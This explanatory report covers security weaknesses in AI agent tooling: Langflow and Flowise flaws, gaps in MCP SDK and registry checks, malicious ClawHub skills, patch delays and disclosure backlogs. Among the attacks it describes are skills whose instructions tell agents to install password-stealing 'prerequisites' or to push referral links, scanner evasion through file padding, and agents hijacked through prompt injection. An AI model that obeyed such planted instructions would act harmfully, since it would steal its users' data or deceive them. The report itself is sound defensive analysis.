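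IBM published its next major bulletin on 28 October. It lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 as affected and 1.13.0 as the only fixed version, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Langflow* (2026). Two of the four Langflow flaws in it score 9.8 and require no account: the auto-login flaw, CVE-2026-93680, and CVE-2026-110186, which lets an attacker run code through the MCP tool list. Trent explains that the two work together. Auto-login gives the attacker an administrator's session, which gives access to tools that can create and run a workflow containing Python code. The bulletin does not specify whether turning off auto-login protects a server from either flaw.

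Langflow's release schedule made the October fix easy to miss. Version 1.13.0, which contained the fix, came out on 22 October, six days before the bulletin. The maintainers released 1.12.8 on the same day without it. Many operators set their installer to accept updates within a series, such as 1.12, but not to move to the next one. An operator on 1.12 with that setting would have received 1.12.8 and still had both critical flaws. The Hacker News found no later 1.12 release as of 2 November.

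Published version ranges could mislead operators too. A module for Metasploit, a widely used program for testing attacks, uses CVE-2026-93680 to list a server's tools without logging in. The module's author lists versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected, so an operator who trusted that range would have thought 1.12.8 was safe, but IBM lists it as vulnerable.

Upgrading also takes work. Version 1.13 turns auto-login off by default, so an operator who has never set a password must prepare the account first or risk being locked out. According to Langflow's documentation, deleting and reinstalling the program to regain access can permanently remove a user's workflows. The operator should also back up the database, secret key and any uploaded files. An operator who followed every IBM bulletin described here would have upgraded at least five times between 2 July and 28 October, and it is understandable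 that some would wait.

Langflow servers often hold access keys for model providers and databases, and installing the new version does not stop attackers from using keys they have already stolen. Cornelißen advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to assume its keys were stolen and to replace them.

IBM's July and October bulletins offered no workaround. But in July, operators could have partly protected themselves without upgrading by turning off auto-login, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) recommends for the auto-login part of the attack. An operator who relied on IBM's bulletin alone might have left auto-login on while waiting for a convenient time to upgrade.

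Version 1.13.0 soon needed an update too. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 1.13.0 that lets a logged-in attacker read or alter stored information without authorization. The flaw scores 8.8, and the entry advises users to install 1.13.1 or later. Because an attacker needs an account to exploit it, this flaw is less urgent than the two critical ones from October.

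### Flowise and the trouble with filters

A repair may fail even when developers understand the danger. Flowise is another open-source tool for building agents, and its developers knew the risk of letting users configure STDIO servers. They therefore accepted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input, but OX Security got past both checks in one step.

The programs Flowise permitted included npx, which was also the gap in Upsonic's filter. With a suitable option, npx ran a command that Flowise would have refused, and the attacker did not need any of the characters that Flowise removed. Blocking that option would not be enough, because npx normally downloads and runs packages, and an attacker can publish one.

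The strength of a filter of this kind depends on how well the developers know every permitted program, including how settings and options change what it does. Langflow's launcher for STDIO servers blocked a list of dangerous environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. The list left out three that affect how a shell behaves, and a stranger could use them to run code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026). IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, a bulletin of 31 July, includes a flaw involving Docker, a program that runs software in containers. Langflow tried to block the Docker options that give a container access to the machine's own files but missed some.

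New features can also make a filter incomplete. Langflow had a list of components that could run code and should not appear in public workflows. IBM (2026) reported in July that several agent components were missing from it. Every time the project adds a component, someone has to remember to check whether it belongs on the list.

Removing the dangerous code path avoids this problem. Flowise could let an administrator define the available servers and let everyone else choose one by name. The user's text would then select an entry and never become part of a command, so it would not need filtering. The maintainers of Anthropic's Git server similarly removed git_init. Users lose a feature this way, which is a considerable loss for a tool whose appeal is that people can connect anything to it.

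The developer has to remove the vulnerable code path from the program, not just hide it in the interface. Letta, like DocsGPT, had only hidden the STDIO option. Langflow had replaced some of its older endpoints for running workflows but left them working. The old endpoints lacked the replacements' check on who owned a workflow, so any logged-in user could run parts of someone else's private workflow.

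A list of permitted values can be a good defence if the legitimate values are few and none of them can do anything unexpected. The usual protection against DNS rebinding is a list of this kind.

### How a library fix reaches a server

DNS rebinding gets around the browser rule that a web page can normally read responses only from the site it came from. The browser identifies a site mainly by name. If an attacker's site switches the network address behind its name to that of the visitor's own machine, the browser still sees the same site and lets the page read replies from an MCP server listening there. If the server has no login, the page can also use its tools.

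The request still contains the recipe site's name in its Host header, which the page cannot forge. A local server can therefore reject any request that names something other than the local machine. The TypeScript SDK has a function that checks the name against a list of permitted ones. Model Context Protocol's *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* describes this check as particularly important for servers without a login or encryption.

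Before version 1.24.0, the TypeScript SDK's protection against DNS rebinding was off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), published on 2 December 2025, gives the flaw a score of 8.1. The flaw affects servers that use HTTP on the user's own machine without a login, but not STDIO servers.

Whether the fix reaches a server depends first on which SDK versions the server's package accepts. If the package accepts any later release in the 1.x series, a new installation gets the corrected SDK even if the server's maintainer does nothing. If the maintainer has pinned an older version, every new installation gets the flawed SDK until the maintainer publishes an update. Existing installations keep the SDK they have. A user who starts the server with npx may also keep running a saved copy, as users of mcp-remote could.

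Some servers also need a change to their own code. The corrected SDK automatically protects local servers that developers create with a particular ready-made function. Developers who instead set up the web part of the server themselves with Express, a popular JavaScript framework, have to install version 1.24.0 of the SDK and add the check to their code. If they only update the SDK, a malicious website can still reach the server.

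A fix in one language's SDK does not protect servers built on another. The Python SDK had the same unsafe default and received its own record on the same day. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) covers the Rust SDK, which was fixed four months later, on 9 April 2026. It also lists related advisories for the Go and Java SDKs. A separate Go library, mcp-go, had the same flaw, and its record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), is dated 27 August, almost nine months after the TypeScript record. The cause and the remedy were public throughout that time, so anyone looking for unprotected libraries knew what to check.

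Majeed and colleagues found that 18.9% of the applications they studied, or about 325, used their own code instead of an official SDK to communicate with servers. When the MCP project fixes a flaw in the client part of an SDK, such as a mistake in the login process, these applications will not get the fix by updating. The figure does not show how many projects the DNS rebinding fix missed, because that flaw was in servers.

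Developers may also leave a new protection off by default so that the update does not break existing installations. Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-11624 describes a server program that added a list of permitted hosts in version 0.25.0 to prevent DNS rebinding, but the default list accepts every host. The program prints a warning when it starts, but users whose host application starts it in the background may never see the warning or learn that updating alone does not protect them.

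### What is known about patch times

The available measurements for agent software mostly end when the maintainer publishes a fix. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* reports an average repair time of 37.3 days in a study of 53 MCP server flaws. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped counting, so that figure is a minimum.

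A recorded repair does not always work, either. A change to the Markdownify server, whose SSRF flaw is one of the 53, restricted it to web addresses outside private networks. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that every known bypass from the project it was taken from would also work here. The paper therefore calls such changes mitigations instead of fixes, and the true time to a working repair may be longer than 37.3 days.

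No published study appears to measure how long users of agent software take to install a fix, or what share of Langflow, Flowise or MCP server installations are out of date. CISA set a 21-day deadline for the first Langflow flaw, but no public data shows how many organisations met it.

Attacks on old flaws are only indirect evidence that servers remain unpatched. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Langflow* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) reports that five Langflow flaws became public on 12 January 2026, when no patch was available. One of them, CVE-2026-0768, was again in how Langflow handles code sent for checking. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on it on 1 September, more than seven months later. The attackers evidently expected to find servers that were still vulnerable, but news of an attack does not show how many they found.

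Repeated internet scans could measure part of this for products that reveal their version number, although many public MCP servers disappear within days. Scans cannot reach STDIO servers, so the best source of data on those is the host application, which starts each server and could record its version.

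## Registry checks, protocol defaults and legal duties

Fixes that depend on every maintainer and user often arrive late or not at all, but other parties can act for many servers at once. A registry can refuse or remove a dangerous server, the MCP project can change what servers do by default, and legislators can require companies to report attacks.

### What registries verify

The official MCP Registry checks who publishes a server, but not what the server does. According to Model Context Protocol, each server's name contains a GitHub account or a web domain, as in "com.example/server". To publish under that name, a developer must prove control of the account or domain. The registry stores only metadata, such as where to find the package and how to start it. The code stays on services such as npm and PyPI, and the MCP project leaves scanning the code to them and to the marketplaces that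 reuse the registry's data.

This was deliberate. Socket, a software security company, quotes Antanavicius, one of the registry's maintainers, as saying that code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would wait until after the first version. The check therefore requires very little work from publishers and the registry's volunteers. The MCP Registry moderation policy warns users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they leave servers with known vulnerabilities in place. A removed entry stays readable with the status "deleted", so each marketplace that copied it has to notice the change.

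A name check stops strangers from publishing under a company's domain. Singh points out in *The State of MCP Registries* that the check does not stop typosquatting, the use of a name that looks like a trusted one. An attacker can register a domain one letter away from the real one and prove that they own it.

Most users find servers through marketplaces that set their own rules. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) covers 17 marketplaces, including Baidu's MCP World with 45,340 entries, MCP.so with 17,858 and Tencent's with 1,088. Guo and colleagues distinguish marketplaces that run servers for their users from those that only index them. A marketplace that hosts a server can shut it down, while an index can only remove the link.

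| Registry | Check or label |
|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Publisher's control of a GitHub account or domain |
| Smithery | "Scanned" label for servers that automated tools have examined (2025) |
| Glama | Security label for every server (2025) |
| MCP.so | No security label (2025) |
| ClawHub, for OpenClaw skills | Since February 2026, scans that can block downloads |

### Uploading a test server

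For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers submitted a weather server to three registries, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. The server's documentation said that it simulated malicious behavior, but all three listed it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use". The suspicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that examined only the code might reasonably have passed it, but anyone who read the documentation would have known to stop the listing.

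In a similar test, 9 of 11 registries accepted a harmless trial package from OX Security. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* attributes this to a lack of review and says only GitHub's managed registry blocked the package, which leaves one registry unaccounted for. The test measures how easily a package gets listed, not how quickly a registry would remove one that had harmed someone. A registry that promises only to check identity could also accept the package without breaking its promise.

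Users can't easily make up for missing checks. *Beyond the Protocol* also describes a study in which 20 people chose servers for a travel assistant from a simulated marketplace. Four of the 13 servers were malicious, and 15 participants chose at least one of them. That is no better than chance, since participants picked about three servers each and three random picks would include a malicious one 71% of the time. After the researchers revealed that four servers were malicious, only one participant found all four, and eight found none. At least 14 said that signs such as star ratings and verified icons could make them more trusting, so wrongly labeling a server as safe is worse than leaving it unlabeled.

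OX recommends that companies keep their own list of approved registries and block the rest. Employees then have fewer options, and the company has to pay someone to maintain the list.

### Listings whose addresses have lapsed

In September 2026, OX published a census of 15,465 servers from the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline. The listings pointed to 5,095 different hostnames, of which more than 100 (over 2%) no longer resolved to any machine. Muncaster reports that some of the domains were for sale.

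Anyone who bought such a domain could put a malicious server at the old address, and clients still configured to use it would connect. The official registry's identity check would not stop the buyer, who would be the domain's rightful owner. If the server's registry name used the same domain, the buyer could probably also publish new versions under that name. A registry could find dead addresses with a daily automated lookup, which would take very little computing for 5,000 names. It would still have to decide how long an address can fail before it removes the listing, since a short outage looks the same at first.

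Li and Gao found that some publishers on MCP.so had pasted their own GitHub access tokens into a public configuration template. Anyone who copied a working token could alter the publisher's code on GitHub without changing the listing or the publisher's identity.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is an email delivery service that publishes an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied that server and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Postmark had not put its own server on npm, so the name was available.

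Koi, a security company, found that the package worked normally up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's address. A careful review of 1.0.15 would have found nothing, and anyone who relied on it would have trusted the next version too. The publisher might also have passed an identity check, having apparently used a real name and a GitHub profile with many genuine projects. On the official registry, the publisher could not have used Postmark's domain but could have listed the copied package under that GitHub account.

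According to The Hacker News (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi nevertheless presents the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months and then turn malicious. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, so Koi's figure of 1,500 a week is close to the total for the package's entire time online. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of those weekly downloads were in active use. Nobody appears to have measured how many emails the publisher received.

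Koi's scanner caught the change by comparing the package's behavior across versions. Registries could do the same for every release, but this would require far more scans than checking only new listings. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but installed copies could keep forwarding mail.

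### ClawHub before and after scanning

In early 2026, anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, the skill marketplace for OpenClaw, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones (12%), of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign.

The skills in this campaign were disguised as useful add-ons, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite", which was a program that stole passwords, access keys and other data. The skill file contained directions to the malware but not the malware itself. On Windows, the download was a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot inspect.

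By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 8%. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a higher count from the security response team Antiy CERT, which by 5 February had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The two counts are hard to reconcile, perhaps because Koi and Antiy treated removed skills or repeated uploads differently. One account uploaded 677 skills, so even a limit on uploads by new accounts would have made the campaign harder to run.

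In response, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. The system first checks whether VirusTotal already has a record of the exact package. If not, it uploads the package, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a clean result does not prove that a skill is safe, since harmful instructions in ordinary language match no virus signature.

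Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two used the same fake prerequisite as the earlier campaign. Another hid its malicious text in a file with 22 MB of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw removed all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are not enough to estimate how often ClawHub misses malicious skills, and Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including Koi's product.

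One of the five, money-radar, shows why even daily scans can miss a change. The skill offered financial advice. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time without editing the skill, so a new scan would examine the same file as before. A scanner could flag the fetching itself, but many legitimate skills also need live data.

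ClawHub added a third kind of scan with NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which assesses a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills from a snapshot taken on 31 May. A language model had combined the scanners' results into a final verdict for each skill, rating 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (38%).

| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by SkillSpector |
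|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 6.8% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | Not compared here | 75.3% |

VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions, so dropping either would leave a gap. However, no person had confirmed the verdicts in the published data, and the model saw the scanners' results before it decided. The table therefore shows what influenced the verdicts but doesn't show which scanner was right.

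Warnings are also hard to use when they appear on more than a third of all skills. *Context Matters* (2026) gives similar rates from an earlier, smaller sample of ClawHub, in which VirusTotal flagged 36% of skills and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 42%. Users who obeyed every warning would lose much of the marketplace, and honest publishers would have to ask for corrections. ClawHub's developers have proposed signing approved skills so users could confirm that the installed files are the ones the scanners examined. Signing would catch a swapped file, but not a change to the list that money-radar fetched.

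### How the authentication rules changed

A registry can list a legitimate server that its operator then leaves open to strangers. The MCP specification could prevent some of these cases by requiring a login, and the project has tightened its rules in every revision since launch. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes the changes.

| Revision | Main change | Problem it addressed |
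|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework | |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Developers had to design their own logins |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server a token is for | A malicious server could obtain tokens meant for another service |
| November 2025 | New recommended way for applications to identify themselves | Automatic registration let in unknown applications |
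| July 2026 | Automatic registration deprecated, and new checks on login replies | A client could send a login code to the wrong service |

The Model Context Protocol specification of March 2025 recommended automatic registration because clients could not know every server in advance and manual registration "would create friction for users". Automatic registration also gave attackers a way to steal accounts, which Zhou and colleagues found on most of the servers they tested.

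Under the method recommended since November 2025, an application identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes its details, including permitted return addresses. An attacker can also publish such a page, but only under a domain they control, which the login page can show to the user.

The July 2026 checks address a "mix-up" attack, which is a particular risk in MCP because one client often connects to many servers. Suppose a user starts logging in to a malicious server, which redirects the browser to the login page of a legitimate service. The user approves, and the legitimate service returns a code. The client still treats the login as the malicious server's and sends the code there. If the legitimate service includes its own identity in the reply, the client can detect the mismatch and stop.

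This protection is still incomplete because, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients must check the identity if it is present, but login services only "should" include it. Model Context Protocol (2026) expects a future version to require clients to reject replies without it. The July revision also forbids clients from reusing one login service's credentials with another.

### Why older servers can stay as they are

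The OAuth rules apply only to servers that use OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the November revision, still listed authorization as optional. A migration guide from the Agentic AI Foundation describes OAuth 2.1 as a requirement of the July 2026 release, but the changelog lists no such change. The current rules for HTTP servers only recommend authentication, so a public server with no login can conform to the newest revision.

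Servers that use OAuth can keep following old rules as long as clients accept them. For example, automatic registration remains available for login services that do not support the newer method. Removing it from the specification would not delete the code from existing servers.

The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions, so full compliance requires a developer whose server relied on them to find another way to keep track of a user's work. The developer could adopt the login changes separately, but has little reason to hurry while clients still connect. The makers of popular hosts could add pressure by refusing outdated servers. Their own users would then lose access to those servers, so a warning with a cutoff date would be a sensible first step.

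### The case for requiring a login by default

Many live remote servers don't require a login, and some operators may intend this. A safer default would mainly help operators who never decided whether to require one, such as the company whose internal server exposed customer records.

An SDK could refuse to start an HTTP server that other machines can reach until the developer sets up a login or turns on an option with a name like "allow public access". OX proposed a similar "dangerous mode" for STDIO commands, and the SDKs' protection against DNS rebinding is a precedent.

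The work of adding OAuth falls first on developers, who have to choose a login service, check and renew tokens, and test the result with several clients. Beginners would have to do this before seeing their first tool run, and many would turn the protection off. An SDK could offer a simpler starting point by generating a random access key when the server first starts. One shared key would keep strangers out but would not identify individual users, so it would suit a personal server better than a company's.

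Larger organisations can move security checks out of individual servers. Model Context Protocol has a stable extension that lets a company grant access to MCP servers through its existing login system. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends putting a gateway in front of remote servers to reject calls without a valid token for the server being called. The same guidance includes a registry of approved tool definitions, so that a later change raises an alert. The company manages one gateway instead of many separate logins, but a mistake in the gateway can expose every server behind it.

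A default login would stop the easiest attack, in which a stranger finds a server's address and starts calling its tools. It would not stop a malicious server or an agent hijacked through prompt injection to act against its user, because the agent already has valid access. Nor would it have helped with the STDIO flaws, since under the specification, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of using OAuth. A poorly built login can also fail. The protection still seems worth the extra setup, provided developers can opt out openly.

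### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, now requires companies to disclose when attackers are exploiting their products, which no registry or protocol can make them do. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, note that companies had previously relied mainly on voluntary sharing.

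Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines.

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
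| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | Within a month |

A manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The report goes to the national response team in the country where the company has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. It can delay this in exceptional cases, because leaked details of an unpatched flaw could help attackers. The Commission adopted further rules on these delays in December 2025.

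The duty covers anyone who supplies software commercially in the EU under their own name, including companies based elsewhere. It also covers products that were already on sale. A company that sells a desktop AI application with an MCP client would normally be a manufacturer, but a volunteer who publishes a free server without making money from it would not. Under the Act, hosting code in an open repository does not count as supplying it commercially, so a registry is not responsible for every server it lists. The Act covers a remote server only if it is part of a product, so many purely online services fall outside it.

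The Act has a middle category for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. The foundation behind MCP may qualify. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and do not face fines under the Act. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists them as users of the platform only "once applicable", and the Act generally applies from 11 December 2027.

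From that date, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must also report the flaw to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. This duty could help volunteers more than the reporting deadlines do, because the companies that profit from a free server or SDK would have to do some of the repair work.

The current duty does not require anyone to look for flaws. Manufacturers would have to report the flaws that researchers such as Padilla found only if attackers exploited them and the manufacturer learned of it. A company that monitors its product poorly may never learn. The 14-day limit for the final report starts only when a remedy exists, so it sets no deadline for the remedy. Manufacturers must tell affected users about an exploited flaw, but they send their reports to authorities, not to a public database. The law also offers little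 protection against someone like the publisher of postmark-mcp, who would be unlikely to report their own attack.

Manufacturers must pay for the staff and procedures needed to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's (CRA) 24-hour reporting deadline, although the Act exempts small companies from fines for missing it. Many producers may not know the duty exists. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by the Open Source Security Foundation and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before.

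The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on schedule, and the reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Companies create an account during their first submission, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* guidance. NCSC Ireland accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, and the company must file again once it is back. As of early December 2026, no public figures seem to show how many reports manufacturers have made, or whether any concerned software for AI agents.

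## Why review falls behind adoption

Security review of agent software works like a queue. Finders add flaws to it by reporting them, and maintainers remove them by releasing fixes. If finders report *a* flaws a day and maintainers repair *b*, then after *t* days:

backlog = starting backlog + (*a* − *b*) × *t*

The backlog of security flaws grows whenever new flaws appear faster than people can resolve them. To resolve a flaw, someone has to scan the code, confirm the finding, report it and write a fix. The slowest of these stages limits the whole process, and speeding up an earlier stage only lengthens the queue for the slowest one.

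### Scanning takes days, reporting takes years

Sun and colleagues timed VIPER-MCP on a random sample of 500 servers. An audit took 926.5 seconds on average, of which the static analysis took only 83. Most of the rest went on getting an agent to trigger the suspected flaw. For all the repositories in their large scan, the calculation is:

39,884 × 926.5 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 428 machine-days

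A hundred machines would finish in just over four days. Keeping up with new software would take fewer. According to Kraishan, the official registry gained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in its first eleven months, or about 65 servers and 217 versions a day. One machine can audit 93 servers a day, so three could audit every new version. In practice they would miss some, because VIPER-MCP can only audit a server that starts and has public code in a supported language.

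Reporting flaws is much slower than scanning for them. Padilla filed 68 advisories in about ten weeks, or 6.8 a week. SonarQube flagged 7.2% of the servers in a smaller sample. If the same share of the 39,884 servers each had one flaw worth reporting, there would be 2,872 flaws, and one person working at Padilla's pace would need 422 weeks, or more than eight years, to report them. Reporting them in the four days that the scan takes would require almost 700 people.

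This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that 7.2% of servers have a flaw worth reporting, and Padilla's ten weeks included research as well as paperwork. The same person would need about 16 weeks for just the 106 flaws that Sun and colleagues confirmed, which is still far longer than the scan takes.

Hiring more finders would shorten the reporting stage but not the next one, because each fix usually depends on a particular project's maintainer.

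### What became of Anthropic's reports

The best public data on this queue comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 and which gives outside organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, reports what they find, and publishes a count for each stage (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the scanned projects are established programs such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, not MCP servers.

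| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

More than 28,000 candidate bugs had received neither an outside review nor a direct report. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity. Findings therefore reach maintainers only as fast as people can review and report them.

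The backlog of reported but unpatched vulnerabilities is growing too. Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 more a day and maintainers patched about three, so the backlog rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that patching rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

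The true backlog is smaller than the raw count because not every report needs a fix. The 3,225 unreviewed reports may include false positives, and a maintainer may reasonably decide that a minor bug isn't worth repairing. Maintainers have also had little time to patch recently reported bugs.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). That is a repair rate of 4.3%, compared with 12.4% using Anthropic's figure of 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are findings with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every finding for which a maintainer has released a patch, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. The larger number is the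 better measure of repairs, but it still leaves about seven in eight reports without a known patch.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares Anthropic's ledger on 8 September and 2 November. Total findings rose by 11,813, and the number marked fixed rose by 15. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, according to VulnCheck, so these changes may not reflect what maintainers did in those two months.

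The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. A jump that large could also mean that Anthropic had only just begun to label duplicates. If VulnCheck is right, a long queue leaves users exposed and wastes the work of finding the flaws.

Companies with paid security teams can respond by fixing more vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic reported that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. A volunteer with one free evening a week can't increase output in the same way.

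The evidence for MCP software is more limited but similar. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. Developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security identified publicly, but many that it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November. Publicity may have sped up those five fixes, or Alt Security may have disclosed those flaws because they were already fixed.

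### The cost of reading AI-written reports

Until recently, maintainers' main complaint about AI-written reports was that they described flaws that did not exist. The reports have since improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) states that the best results on CyberGym, a test of how well models find vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who have to fix the real flaws as well as reply to the reports.

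The curl project, whose data transfer program is part of a vast number of other products, used to pay a bounty for each confirmed vulnerability. It ended the payments in January 2026, after a flood of poor AI-written reports, to remove the incentive to send them. AI has made a plausible report almost effortless to write, so people can submit many and hope that one pays.

The problem persisted with stronger models. In May, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five findings reported as "confirmed" and was left with one low-severity flaw. By November he had received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 that VulnCheck broke down, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still awaiting a decision.

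Those results measure something different from Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real. That figure covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers choose not to fix as real. A maintainer who counts only new vulnerabilities that need repair will get a lower percentage. Curl is also an old and heavily tested program, so its remaining flaws may be unusually hard to find.

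Severity ratings add to maintainers' work. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If almost every report is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the rating to decide which to read first.

Since 26 October, curl's maintainers have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, citing an "avalanche" of reports. They no longer have to run a private process for each minor flaw, and other people can help, but attackers can also read about those flaws before a fix exists. Few small MCP projects have ever had a private process for handling reports.

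Anthropic addresses its own review queue with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings without human review to maintainers who opt in. This clears Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges this and recommends the service to projects that already keep up with the verified reports they receive. The service accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure or users' security, and new projects rarely qualify. Most MCP servers are new and obscure, so the service will probably not reach them.

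Sending fewer, better-checked reports may work better. KIberblick searches for vulnerabilities with AI assistance and checks each finding, with a demonstration the maintainer can reproduce, before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small, and the figures come from the people who run the service, who may have chosen responsive projects. Still, in terms of the queue, careful checking lowers *a* and probably raises *b*.

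Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws, and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the change takes effect in 2027 and that Anthropic made it because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. But the MCP maintainers in the study of 53 flaws took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw, counting only the flaws they fixed. Unless maintainers get faster, serious flaws will more often become public before a fix is available.

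### Why a finished review expires

A review covers one version of a server. When the server changes, reviewers have to repeat some of the work, so reviewed software can return to the queue.

Kraishan's census measured how often this happens in the official registry. Of the 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the next (37,160 pairs) on the three things the registry records: the server's description, packages and remote endpoints. Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of these.

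| Change between versions | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote endpoint added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote endpoint removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

Silent changes appeared in 40.6% of these 8,900 servers, or about 17% of the whole registry. The registry-wide share is lower because most servers had only one version and so could not have changed by this measure.

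These rates include rewording that needs no new review, but they miss code changes because Kraishan did not compare the code of successive versions. A new version with the same description, package name and endpoint counts as unchanged even if the publisher rewrote the whole program.

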